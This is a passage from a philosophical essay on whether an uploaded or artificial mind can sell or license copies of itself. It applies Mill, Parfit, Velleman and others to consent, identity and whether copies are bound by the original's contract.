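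A developer might also rely on a mind's reputation. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction, describes LoadBear, an emulated mind whose instances have announced the terms on which strangers may start new copies. It likens the terms to a software licence, a contract or an oath. Rothbard would consider the oath the right comparison for the copies' work. Someone who starts a LoadBear can reasonably expect it to keep its word, but doesn't own its cooperation.

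### When someone can edit the will

Rothbard's argument assumes that people change their minds, and a developer could try to prevent this. It could stop each copy every evening and restart it from the same save, so that no copy worked long enough to tire of the job. The developer would then always have a willing worker, without anyone having transferred their will. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests considering a right for digital people to leave certain conditions permanently, which would prohibit reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. Without such a right, Rothbard's right to quit would do little for a copy, because the developer could erase its resignation.

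A developer might also edit the file so that its copies could not refuse. Block takes up Kinsella's suggestion that someone may invent a "zombie" pill that removes a person's will. Block argues that if such a pill is possible, the obstacle to selling one's will is only technical. Barnett partly agrees, and limits his argument to commitments that drugs, brainwashing or psychosurgery have not made possible. He would not enforce a promise to undergo such a procedure. But he thinks that someone who voluntarily went through with it might be committing a non-fatal kind of suicide, and that the master would become legally responsible for her as his ward.

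Unlike the person who takes the pill, an edited copy has no chance to refuse, because the developer changes the file before the copy exists. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises this difficulty about Emma, an imaginary AI whose developer hopes to justify her treatment by engineering her consent. Emma would have to consent to the engineering before it had given her the capacity or inclination to do so. The lawyer could agree on the copy's behalf, but on Barnett's account she cannot give up even her own right to refuse psychosurgery, and if the copy is someone else, the copy's right was never hers to waive. If the developer makes the edit anyway and it works, the copy will have no contrary will, so Rothbard's argument will not protect it.

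## If the right can be sold, is it wrong to sell it?

A sale can be possible and still be one that the law should refuse to enforce. People can transfer a kidney by selling it, but almost every country forbids the sale. Even if Block is right that a mind can transfer rights in herself, philosophers who condemn selling oneself into slavery have objections that don't depend on the sale being impossible. Most of them had only human beings in mind, so the claims below about copying are again inferences from their arguments.

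### Mill on the freedom to stop being free

The best-known objection is in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He believes that society may restrict what an adult does only to protect other people. Yet he agrees with his country's law, which treated a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void, even though such a sale seems to harm nobody else.

Mill thinks we should leave people alone because a person's choice is evidence that she finds what she chose desirable or at least bearable, and because she will usually do best if she pursues her good in her own way. But a person who sells herself into slavery gives up every later use of her freedom, so her remaining a slave is no evidence that she wants to be one. The contract therefore removes the reason for respecting it. Mill concludes that respect for freedom can't extend to being "free not to be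 free".

This argument doesn't apply to a licence that the seller can cancel. Suppose Hanson's contract lawyer grants a non-exclusive licence of this kind, and so keeps her own time and hardware. She can withdraw her permission if she comes to hate the idea of a thousand other lawyers who remember her childhood, so leaving it in place is evidence that she still finds the arrangement acceptable. Mill's presumption in favour of voluntary acts therefore supports letting her grant the licence, as far as her own interests are concerned.

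An irrevocable licence is a harder case. The lawyer gives up control over one matter and keeps her freedom in all others, whereas slavery takes away all of a person's freedom. Mill also accepts that ordinary life continually requires people to consent to some limit on their freedom. But his point about evidence applies in full to the one matter she has given up. If the developer is still making copies ten years later, that isn't evidence that she still wants it to.

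Mill also thinks people should have some freedom to back out of perhaps all contracts except those about "money or money's worth". A price can't be enough to bring a contract under that exception, since slaves had prices too, so a developer can't rely only on having paid $1,000,000 for a copying licence. As with Rothbard and Barnett, the answer may differ between a file already delivered, which looks much like goods, and a duty to supply new saves, which looks more like a personal relationship. Mill cites the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that contracts for personal relations or services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time.

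Mill considers Humboldt's reasoning too simple, because a person who encourages others to rely on her takes on new obligations to them. A developer that built a data centre for the lawyer's copies would have a real complaint if she backed out. Mill thinks such obligations matter a great deal morally but should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave an agreement. That suggests the lawyer should be able to stop further deliveries, though she may owe the developer something for its wasted investment.

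Assignment comes closest to slavery. A buyer who holds the whole copying right may be able to stop the lawyer from restarting after a crash or moving to a new machine. She has formally sold only one right, but all her later choices depend on it, so Mill's objection is again nearly as strong. If the contract leaves her the permissions she needs to keep running, the assignment is much closer to an irrevocable licence, except that she also can't make copies for her own purposes.

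### What cancelling a licence can't undo

Frederick, who would allow people to sell themselves for a time but not for life, gives a different reason for caring whether a sale can be undone. He thinks each person has to discover by trial and error what sort of life will fulfil her, and that she can test a guess only by living it. He allows that some people might flourish as slaves, and imagines a person so tormented by making decisions that she would be better off obeying someone else's poor ones. But nobody can know that a life which suits her now will still suit her in twenty years. A lifelong contract could trap her in a mistake, so Frederick would limit the term to something like five years.

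This objection is weaker against the lawyer's licence, which leaves her free to try other lives, though it may spoil some of them. She might discover that she can't enjoy practising law when a thousand copies do the same work for less, and she couldn't withdraw an irrevocable licence. A fixed term would help, but the parties would have to agree on whose time to count. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If the lawyer runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain, a five-year contract will last 5,000 subjective years for her. Frederick worries about how much of a person's life a mistake uses up, which suggests counting her subjective years.

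Even a revocable licence can't be fully undone. Cancelling it stops the developer from starting new copies but doesn't affect those already running. If the copies are people, ending them to correct the lawyer's mistake would be killing them.

In *On Liberty*, Mill discusses a similar problem in marriage. He observes that when a contract brings third parties into existence, both of the original parties have obligations to them, so a couple who separate still have obligations to their children. By analogy, the lawyer and the developer could each leave the deal and still owe something to the copies. Mill describes causing the existence of a human being as "one of the most responsible actions in the range of human life". He calls it a crime against the child to create someone who lacks at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence.

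Mill's defence of liberty therefore covers the lawyer only where the licence concerns herself. He complains that fathers treat their children as if they were literally parts of them, and insists that liberty entitles nobody to decide for someone else by pretending that "the affairs of another are his own affairs". The lawyer is unusual because she might sincerely believe that the copy's affairs are her own.

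He also has an objection that most liberals today would find alarming. He thinks that people who have many children in an overpopulated country commit a serious offence against everyone who works for a living, because the children will compete for work and reduce wages. He defends the laws of some European countries that forbade couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family. If a few extra children can be an offence of this kind, so can a licence to make a million copies of a trained lawyer that all start work the same afternoon. This would be a reason to restrict copying even if the licence is revocable, the copies are happy and nobody has given up any freedom. But anyone who uses the argument has to explain why it doesn't also justify the marriage laws. The speed of copying may be part of the answer, since wages can adjust to a rising birth rate over decades.

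### Protecting freedom or protecting self-rule

Readers disagree about the basis of Mill's ban on slavery contracts. He was a utilitarian, who judged rules by their effects on happiness, but Fuchs (2001) reports in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism* that critics accuse him of abandoning utilitarianism and treating personal autonomy as the greatest good in itself. The basis of the ban affects whether it extends to copying licences. If the ban is based on happiness, the answer depends on how such deals usually turn out, and nobody has any experience of them. If it is based on freedom or autonomy, the effects on happiness matter less, and the answer depends on what a licence does to the seller's control of her life.

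In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) explains that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin derives a general principle from Mill's example of the slavery contract. Under this principle, the state may override a person's choice for her own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for her. Dworkin thinks this justifies laws requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets, as well as the ban on slavery contracts.

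Dworkin's principle leaves the lawyer considerable freedom to sell. If she sells an irrevocable licence for $1,000,000, she loses one option for good, but the money may let her give up work, study or buy her own hardware. It is hard to argue that a ban would leave her with more freedom. An assignment that covers restarts, however, would bring her perhaps a little more money while letting the buyer block all her other options by refusing to let her restart. A law that required every assignment to leave her permission to restart would work much like a helmet law, because she would give up little and it would protect nearly all her other options.

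Sneddon argues that Dworkin protects the wrong thing. Sneddon thinks freedom matters because it serves autonomy, and he distinguishes two kinds. *Shallow autonomy* is a feature of particular choices. Someone who wants coffee, and is content to want it, drinks it autonomously. *Deep autonomy* is a feature of a person who rules her own life. A choice can be autonomous in the shallow sense and still destroy the chooser's self-rule, as when someone calmly and sincerely sells herself into slavery. Sneddon thinks society may then limit the choice to protect her self-rule. Arthur Kuflik also holds that people may not surrender their autonomy, in *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984).

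Self-rule explains what is wrong with a full assignment better than a count of options does. Suppose the buyer has approved every restart the lawyer has asked for, so she has lost no options so far. If she has to stay on good terms with him to be sure of waking up, she will still hesitate to turn down his work or criticise him in public. He influences her decisions without refusing her anything. On a view like Kuflik's or Sneddon's, that looks like a surrender of autonomy even if the buyer is kind.

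An irrevocable licence for copies that work elsewhere doesn't have this effect. The lawyer no longer decides what happens to one version of her mind, but she still runs her own life, as does a novelist who can't unpublish a candid memoir. The licence becomes a problem if the developer uses the copies to learn how to influence her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". A developer that wants to hire the lawyer cheaply could try fifty opening offers on fifty copies and then make her the one that worked best. The contract could forbid this, but she would find it very difficult to detect because the negotiation would seem ordinary to her.

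### A gift or a sale

All these arguments concern what the seller gives up. In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin considers the possibility that some things may be given away but not sold. Parents may place a child for adoption, for example, but may not charge for it. If the copying right belongs in this category, the lawyer may let a charity run a copy of her for free, but may not grant any paid licence, however easy it is to cancel. This rule would forbid more commercial deals than Mill's argument does, but permit gifts he might condemn, such as giving someone the power to refuse her restarts.

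The comparison with adoption has some force, since a copying licence also places a person under somebody else's control. Putting a price on that person would treat her as goods. The lawyer could reply that she is charging for permission to start a copy, and that no copy exists when she signs. That makes her more like an egg donor than a parent who sells a child, and countries disagree about whether egg donors should be paid more than their expenses.

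Banning the lawyer's fee would not stop the developer from selling the copies' work. If she gives her permission for free, the developer can still charge clients and keep what it would have paid her. Unless the ban also covered the developer's profits, it would mainly transfer money from minds to companies. The ban would also hurt minds with little else to sell. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a group of copies may depend for its livelihood on the intellectual property its members embody. A mind that can't otherwise pay its hosting bill may be safer with a paid licence than without one.

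Mill discusses a narrower restriction. He thinks society must tolerate gambling, and asks whether it must also tolerate people who keep gambling houses. One argument is that if an activity is otherwise permissible, making money from it can't turn it into a crime. The opposing argument is that the state may want people to decide for themselves, without pressure from persuaders who profit from one answer and can't be impartial. Mill thinks this second argument has considerable force, but declines to say whether it justifies punishing the keeper while the gambler goes free. A similar rule for copying would let the lawyer take a fee but forbid agents to earn a commission for each mind they sign up. This seems easier to defend than a ban on all payment, since it addresses pressure on the seller and lets her keep the income.

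### Did she really choose?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg holds in *Harm to Self* (1986) that courts are justified in refusing to enforce slavery contracts because they can't be confident that a particular seller knew what she was doing and wasn't under pressure. This avoids Mill's puzzle about being free not to be free, since a court can doubt that one seller agreed voluntarily without denying that people can agree to such things.

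Frederick also cites Feinberg's argument that slavery contracts could harm outsiders. The public would have to pay to monitor the contracts, and people who knew about the slaves might become distressed or callous. Frederick replies that the parties can pay for the monitoring, and that society already tolerates nationalist politics, which can also make people callous. The argument from voluntariness is more useful for copying, because it concerns the seller and doesn't depend on how the public reacts.

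An example in *On Liberty* shows how doubts of this kind can justify interference. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man only risks falling and knows it, the bystander may warn him but not stop him, unless the man is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly.

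How sure a court needs to be that the seller consented should depend on what the seller stands to lose. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* observes that consent to giving a stranger a kidney requires much stronger evidence than consent to a routine procedure that benefits the patient. A revocable licence could require fairly little evidence, because a mind that signed in confusion can cancel later. An irrevocable licence needs better evidence. An assignment that covers the lawyer's own restarts might need more evidence than any court could obtain, in which case the court should treat it like a slavery contract.

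The hardest case is a mind whose buyer built it, runs its hardware and shaped its wishes. Control of the hardware already puts pressure on the mind. It is like a tenant whose employer is also her landlord, except that eviction could end the mind's existence. The buyer doesn't have to make a threat, since the mind can work out what may happen if it refuses.

The buyer may also control what the seller believes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes an imaginary emulation, Emma, whose developer repeatedly tricks her into thinking that she has escaped into the real world. The developer erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she makes a choice it dislikes. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values and to copying herself. A developer that wanted licences could use the same methods to make her eager to be copied instead. It could offer her thousands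 of practice contracts and adjust her after each refusal. She would then be unable to tell the real contract from a test, and the training would have removed her inclination to refuse it.

A buyer that runs the hardware could get a signature without changing her wishes at all. Emma's developer discovers that for many office tasks she is most productive when she believes that she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. A host could look for the state of mind in which she is most likely to sign. Suppose the lawyer would refuse an offer 99 times out of 100. The host restarts her 500 times from the same save, varying the wording and her mood, and keeps one instance that accepts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one signature is

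1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The surviving instance can truthfully say that nobody threatened her and that she decided in one sitting. But her signature is almost no evidence of what she wants, because the host could keep rerunning her and would very probably have obtained a signature even if she didn't want to sell. Mill could treat a choice as evidence of what a person wants because a buyer in 1859 couldn't rerun the seller.

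A host that did this would already have copied her without permission, and probably killed several hundred people. But the contract would look the same as an honest one. If doubt about whether a contract was voluntary is a reason not to enforce it, a court should be reluctant to enforce any irrevocable licence that a mind signed while running on the buyer's machines.

### Wishes made to order

The buyer might avoid both deception and reruns by creating a mind that is delighted to be copied from its first moment. It is harder to say what is wrong with this, because everyone's wishes come from somewhere and parents try hard to shape their children's. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that designing AIs to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, although particular ways of doing it may be. They think an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they don't treat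 consent as enough, especially when someone has engineered it. They would also try not to create minds that will probably live in misery, even if those minds would endorse having been created. On this view, an engineered wish to be copied doesn't make a licence wrong, but it makes the mind's agreement a poor guide to whether the licence is good for it.

The philosopher Steve Petersen goes further. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes his Person-o-matic, an imaginary machine that makes artificial persons to order. Petersen argues that someone may use it to create persons who want above all else to serve us. Adam Bales opposes this kind of arrangement in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), arguing that it would violate the servants' autonomy.

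Part of the disagreement is about whether creating a willing licensor means overriding someone's existing wishes. The Person-o-matic sets a person's wishes before she exists, so it never changes the mind of someone who wanted something else. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that Emma's developer can't do this, because it has to cultivate her values through long training, and for much of that time someone with her own wishes already exists. If developers can produce a willing licensor only by training, Petersen's defence doesn't cover what they would do.

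The paper also gives reasons to doubt that setting the wishes in advance would be harmless. It discusses an example from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza: Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument designed to take intense pleasure in diving into the Sun and transmitting its findings as it dissolves. They argue that if the mission were trivial enough, Sun Probe's willingness to die for it would show a lack of self-respect, and its makers would have done wrong. Another objection is that makers of willing servants may leave them no chance to reflect on their values and change them.

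Both complaints apply to some minds that want to be copied. A mind that values its own interests might still enjoy the thought of having many successors, and might ask for a good price and decent treatment for them. A mind that would license itself to anyone, for nothing and on any terms, looks more like a Sun Probe with a trivial mission. Whether the mind could come to dislike being copied also matters. If its maker has removed that possibility, we can learn very little about the mind from its enthusiasm, which reflects the maker's commercial plans.

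A mind engineered to work willingly for nothing may still be owed payment. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that Emma's developer plausibly exploits her even if she cheerfully files tax returns for free, because she never dealt with the developer as an equal and the developer shaped the attitudes that make her cheerful. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that aligned AIs (those whose goals match what people want of them) may be due compensation for the great benefits they provide, and misaligned ones for the restrictions that public safety requires. They add that developers could save the states of early systems and benefit those systems later. If a developer owes a mind such compensation, it owes it even if the mind never asked for a fee.

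Engineered wishes also weaken the best defence of revocable licences. The lawyer's power to cancel protects her because she may come to want to use it, and if she doesn't use it, that is evidence that she is content. But a developer that can adjust a mind's wishes can make sure the mind never wants to cancel. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* points out that Emma's psychology changes so much during training that her consent at one stage doesn't guarantee her consent at another. A developer could also use training to keep her consenting for ever. So although Mill's argument has little force against a revocable licence from an independent upload, it applies to the same licence from a mind whose buyer goes on shaping what she wants.

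### Could consent to duplication be void?

Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, discuss whether museums and schools may use AI to create interactive versions of Holocaust survivors, so that students can go on asking them questions. One difficulty they raise is that perhaps nobody can truly consent to being digitally duplicated, just as nobody can truly consent to being a slave.

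The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm introduced the term "digital duplicate" for partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. One example is a program that researchers made to write like the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Such a program may imitate someone well without being a person. If it isn't a person, the reasons for voiding a slavery contract don't seem to apply. A survivor whose duplicate answers questions in a classroom is as free as she was. She may have good reasons to object to what it says in her name, but those are reasons to let her refuse or withdraw.

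Danaher and Nyholm themselves think duplicates are permissible under certain conditions, which Kozlovski and Makhortykh apply to the survivors. The conditions are informed consent, some positive value, transparency towards the people who deal with the duplicate, adequate protection against harm, and an occasion that does not require the real person's presence. The consent must cover the duplicate's "ongoing use" as well as its creation. If that means the person must continue to consent, a revocable licence can meet the consent condition, but an irrevocable one fails it as soon as she changes her mind.

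Consent is also worth less if a buyer can do without it. Kozlovski and Makhortykh recount that OpenAI asked the actress Scarlett Johansson in 2024 for permission to clone her voice for ChatGPT. She declined, and a scandal followed because one of ChatGPT's voices sounded uncannily like hers. They ask how similar a representation has to be before it requires the person's permission. The lawyer faces the same problem if a developer can train a system to write contracts in her manner without reading her file. She may then accept a poor offer because, if she refused, she would be imitated anyway and receive no fee.

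The comparison with slavery becomes more serious when the copy is a person. The lawyer can consent to a stranger having her memories, to competition from her copies and to the loss of some privacy, because these things happen to her. But the copy is the one who will wake up in the developer's data centre and have to do work it didn't choose. If the copy is a different person from the lawyer, her consent can't replace its own.

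## Is a copy bound by what the original signed?

The copy may think of itself as the person who signed. Suppose Hanson's contract lawyer signs a licence under which every copy of her will work for the developer for ten years, and saves her pattern an hour later. A copy started from that save remembers reading the clauses, arguing about the fee and sincerely agreeing to the terms. As far as it can tell, the developer is only asking it to keep a promise it made.

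Whether the copy remembers the contract depends on when the save was made. If the developer used a save from the morning and the lawyer signed in the afternoon, the copy would have no memory of signing and would probably see the contract as someone else's obligation. A careful developer will insist on a save made after the signature, so suppose that the developer has one.

### Whose signature does the copy remember?

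The simplest account is that the copy remembers signing because it is the lawyer who signed. But the original is that lawyer too, so the copy and the original would be the same person, even though the original is spending the fee while the copy works in a data centre. Someone could accept this and say that a person, like a novel, can be in many places at once.

Another way to count the copy as a signer comes from a puzzle that philosophers call *fission*. A surgeon transplants each half of a man's brain into a different head, and two people wake up with his memories. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) defends the view, which he credits to David Lewis and Denis Robinson, that two people shared the man's body all along and the operation only separated them. If we extend this view to copying, a lawyer with 99 copies was a hundred people when she signed, and all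 of them signed. Strangely, the number of people who signed an open-ended licence would then depend on how many copies the developer later decides to start.

The English philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about identity. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he compares a person's survival with a nation's. Once we know how far England's people and institutions carried on after the Norman Conquest, nothing is left to discover about whether the same nation survived. Parfit holds that a person's identity likewise consists in more specific links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. He calls such direct links *connectedness*, which comes in degrees, and an overlapping chain of them *continuity*.

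In Parfit's fission case, as Noonan sets it out, a surgeon divides a man's brain and two people wake up, each with one half. They can't both be the original, and nothing favours either of them, so neither is. But if the surgeon had destroyed one half, the man would have survived with the other. It would be irrational for him to pay the surgeon to do that, because a second success doesn't make the operation a failure. Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) summarises his view of what does matter as a combination of connectedness and continuity "with any cause". Reading a file onto a second machine is a cause, so on this view each of the lawyer's hundred copies gives her what matters in survival, even if none of them is strictly her.

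The remaining account is that each copy is a new person from its first moment, with memories of what someone else did. This seems natural because the original never went away. But being a new run of an old file can't be enough to make the copy a new person, since the original is also a new run of an old file whenever she restarts. Otherwise, a mind could escape her debts by rebooting. Bostrom and Shulman hold that moving from one computer to another can satisfy a mind's interest in survival, so they would not count every new run as a new person.

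The defender might reply that the copy is new only because the original still exists. But suppose a fire destroys the original's machine one second before the copy starts. The copy then looks like a restored backup, and most people would expect it to honour the original's contracts. If the fire comes one second later, the copy is, on this view, someone new who owes nothing, although its memories and its machine are the same. Philosophers who make identity depend on the absence of rivals face the same objection about fission.

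### Messages that reach the copy

In *Persons in Prospect*, the philosopher David Velleman gives a reason why it matters when two minds divide. He discusses Parfit's Branch-Line Case, in which a machine scans Parfit and builds a replica of him on Mars, but leaves the original with a damaged heart and a few days to live. The two talk by videophone, and the replica promises to look after Parfit's wife and children and finish his book. Parfit thinks this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, but admits that he finds this hard to believe after speaking to the replica.

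Velleman thinks the difficulty is well founded. When someone looks forward to an outing, the thought is stored in memory, and a later self retrieves it and takes the "I" in it to mean himself without having to work out who was meant. Velleman compares this to a message in a bottle addressed to "you", meaning whoever finds it. He argues that this channel from one's present thoughts to a future subject matters much more in survival than resemblance does. The dying man can no longer store a thought that the replica will retrieve, so even if the replica finishes the book, it will not fulfil any hope he has formed since the scan.

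Velleman doesn't discuss contracts, but his account can be applied to the lawyer's. The copies inherit only what she resolved before the save, and each can think "I promised" about those commitments as directly as she can. If she and the developer agree next year to extend the copies' service from ten years to fifteen, the copies already running will have no memory of agreeing, and she will have no better access to their wishes than any other outsider. Velleman's argument therefore gives the developer some support for the clauses she signed before the save but none for later amendments.

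A copy may be able to remember the original's promise as its own, but that is a fact about the copy's memory and concern, and it doesn't settle whether the copy owes the work.

### The work and the fee

If the copy is the signer, the developer is enforcing a person's own promise to serve for ten years. That promise is open to the objections to voluntary slavery contracts. According to Rothbard and Barnett, even the original could not have bound herself to work with no right to quit. Every copy would also be a signer, which the developer would not want, because each could claim the fee and any power the lawyer had to cancel the licence.

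If the copy is someone else, the lawyer has promised another person's labour, which she can no more do than promise her sister's. She may also have duties to the copy. Velleman argues that people who have a child take on obligations that they can't contract out to others, except in the child's best interests. A copy wakes as a trained adult and doesn't need raising, but it does need hardware to live, and a lawyer who leaves that entirely to the developer has handed over responsibility for the copy's survival.

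The developer would like the copy to owe the work the lawyer agreed to do, but to have no claim to the money the lawyer is due. Neither view of identity supports this, because a copy that is the same person as the lawyer has both the obligation and the claim, and a copy that is a different person has neither.

### One minute old and ten years old

Parfit's position might avoid having to treat the copy as either the signer or a stranger. He suggests that when an important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can plausibly claim that it matters less. He applies this to punishment, comparing a convict's later self to a sane accomplice, who deserves less punishment if he was less involved. He also applies it to promises. If a person has only weak psychological connections to the self who made a promise long ago, it becomes more plausible to say that the promise no longer binds him.

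A copy that has been running for one minute has almost everything in common with the signer, including her memories and intentions. After ten years in the developer's data centre, it may have forgotten the signing, changed its mind about the law and made friends she has never met. Hanson expects members of very large copy families to try hard to be different from one another, including in their values. He cites identical twins, who he says differ more if they live together than if they grow up apart. On Parfit's approach, the copy might be bound at the start and largely free after ten years.

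That sounds reasonable until we compare the copy with other minds who might have to perform the contract.

| Who has to perform | Experience since the save | Connection to the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that started a minute ago | One minute | Almost complete |
| Copy that has worked for ten years | Ten years | Much weaker |
| Copy started today from a ten-year-old save | None | Complete |
| The original, ten years after signing | Ten years | Much weaker |

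If a copy is bound by its connection to the person who signed, then a copy that the developer takes out of storage after ten years would be more firmly bound than the signer herself, who has had those years to change. A copy running at a thousand times human speed could lose its commitment within a week, because it would live through years of experience in that time. The developer can also keep its copies bound forever by restarting them every evening from the same save.

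Parfit's own view supports the developer less than this. He considers someone who says, "I, and all my later selves, shall help you", and finds it plausible to reply that a person can bind only her present self. A promise on behalf of "me and all my copies" seems open to the same reply. He sees no such difficulty with receiving a promise, since anyone can promise to help a friend and all the friend's later selves. By analogy, the developer could promise decent treatment to the lawyer and all her copies, and each copy could hold the developer to that promise without owing it ten years' work.

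Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. The man signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as merely his later self. Years later he does ask, and Parfit thinks she might well feel that she can't be released from her promise, because the young man she made it to no longer exists.

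The lawyer could similarly tell the developer to treat any copy that wants to leave as a corrupted version of her and hold it to the contract. But in *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) points out a flaw in the Russian's plan. If one self can't bind another, the young man had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The lawyer's instructions fail for the same reason, because the ten years she is giving away belong to the copy.

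Beck argues that on Parfit's view nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise, and even the Russian's marriage would be in doubt, because his wife has changed as well. This is a serious problem, because a theory that frees the ten-year-old copy on the grounds of weak connections also frees the original from her mortgage. Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes such conclusions more plausible, not that it entails them. He allows that we might think of later selves as inheriting commitments, as some people think children inherit their parents'. He also notes that promising is a conventional practice, so changes in our beliefs about identity may not undermine it.

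A society of digital minds could adopt a convention that copies inherit contracts, and Parfit's account of persons would not rule this out. Whether the convention would be fair depends on who benefits from the contracts and who bears the burdens.

### A hundred instances and one fee

Suppose the developer pays the original 1,000 for permission to start 99 copies. Each copy will bear a net cost of 50, say the part of its hardware debt that its wages don't cover. The figures leave out whatever value the copies get from being alive.

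If the lawyer counts only what happens to the original, she gains 1,000. If she thinks she is equally likely to find herself as any of the hundred instances, her expected result is

(1,000 − 99 × 50) / 100 = (1,000 − 4,950) / 100 = −39.5.

Whether the contract brings her a windfall or a loss depends on which way of counting we use. With equal weights, the fee would have to be 4,950 for her to break even.

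Otsuka (2017), in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, argues that it is rational to anticipate the experiences of someone who comes from one's own fission, but not those of a replica. Copying a file looks more like making a replica than like dividing a brain. If Otsuka is right and the comparison holds, the lawyer may expect the 1,000 and nothing else, although she might still care about the copies as she would about other people.

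An argument for equal weights could start from a principle of the philosopher Adam Elga. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) describes it as the rule that someone who is confident that her world contains several individuals in states that feel exactly like hers should think it equally likely that she is any one of them. If all hundred instances wake in identical grey rooms, Elga's principle implies that, before anyone tells them which is the original, each should be 99 per cent confident that it is a copy. Its expected result is then 0.99 × (−50) + 0.01 × 1,000, which is again −39.5.

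The principle is controversial. Azhar and colleagues argue that Elga's case for it is circular, because one of his thought experiments relies on a claim that is justified only if the principle is true. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who draws a ticket from a drum of a hundred knows the odds, whereas an instance in a grey room has no evidence either way, which is different from having evidence that the odds are equal.

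Even if Elga is right, his principle applies only to what an instance should believe in the grey room. The lawyer at her desk knows who she is, and no lottery will decide which of the hundred she becomes.

Noonan makes a related point in reply to the philosopher Jacob Ross. In Ross's example, a man must choose between two operations. After the first, one person wakes up and suffers ten years of torture. After the second, two people wake up, and a coin toss decides which suffers ten years and which suffers nine. Averaging gives 9.5 years for the second operation, so it seems to be in the man's interest, even though it only adds a victim. Noonan denies that anyone involved can expect 9.5 years. On the view he defends, two people are already present before the second operation, and both know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine.

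If we apply Noonan's reply to the licence, the hundred people who sign know that one of them will receive 1,000 and that 99 will each lose 50. None of them faces a gamble worth −39.5. Averaging would also give the developer an easy way to improve its offer. If it added another hundred copies who each lost only 30, the average would rise to

(1,000 − 4,950 − 3,000) / 200 = −34.75.

The contract would look better to the lawyer even though a hundred more people would lose money. A signer who cared equally about every instance would do better to look at the total, which falls from −3,950 to −6,950.

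So −39.5 is a poor forecast of what will happen to the lawyer. The calculation is still useful because it shows her that her gain of 1,000 depends on leaving out 99 people who remember agreeing to the deal.

### The case for holding copies to the deal

There is a case for binding copies anyway. A new copy shares the signer's reasons, so if she liked the work and thought the terms fair, it does too. Parents often guess badly what a child will want twenty years later, but the signer can predict the copy's first thoughts from her own. If the copy refuses as soon as it wakes, that may be a sign that she would not have accepted the terms if she had to do the work, and agreed only because she expected to be the one who kept the fee.

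A convention of this sort might also benefit the copies, because minds whose copies could be trusted would get better terms from lenders and employers. Bostrom and Shulman think that related AI instances may have collective rights and responsibilities. They point out that we already hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that two instances may be more closely related than a person is to her distant past self. This argument fits a copy well in its first week, when it has barely diverged from the original.

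Hanson describes several ways to make copy families reliable. A lender might refuse to lend to any upload if another copy in its family had purposely defaulted, or it might lend to the family as a whole. In a footnote, he suggests that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does, which he calls viable but perhaps not optimal. If the punishment were a fine, members could insure against it. For example, if each wrongful act carried a fine of 2,000 and a family of a hundred expected one a year, insurance would cost each member about 20 a year, plus the insurer's margin.

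These arrangements differ in how much they impose on someone who agreed to nothing. A lender who turns down a new copy because another copy of the same mind defaulted may be treating it unfairly, but the new copy can still work for whomever it likes. Joint liability goes further by making the copy repay a loan that someone else may have spent. Business partners accept that kind of risk when they choose each other, but a copy doesn't choose the minds it shares an origin with. None of Hanson's arrangements requires the law to make a copy serve for ten years.

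Sharing the signer's reasons also doesn't mean sharing her promise. Identical twins with the same tastes might both be glad to take the same job, but an employer who has hired one can't require the other to do it. The copy's situation differs from the signer's in a way that affects those reasons, because the contract would pay her 1,000 but will cost the copy 50.

When a human signs a contract, the person who does the work is the one who received the money. Parfit accepts that compensation depends on personal identity, and that a benefit to one person can't compensate for a burden on another. He thinks that if identity is less deep than we suppose, we may give this fact less weight, and may more readily accept that large benefits to some people outweigh smaller burdens on others. That would not justify the lawyer's contract, which gives 1,000 to one instance and takes 4,950 from the rest.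 If the fee were 10,000, the benefit would outweigh the burdens, but the copies would still bear those burdens for someone else's benefit.

The analogy with inheritance supports the same conclusion. Heirs commonly have to settle a dead parent's debts from the estate, but not from their own wages if the estate is empty. The shared responsibilities Bostrom and Shulman discuss concern things the instances also share, such as intellectual property or a reputation. A copy that takes a share of the fee might fairly take on a share of the repayment if the deal falls through, but a copy left with only the memory of signing is in the position of an heir to an empty estate.

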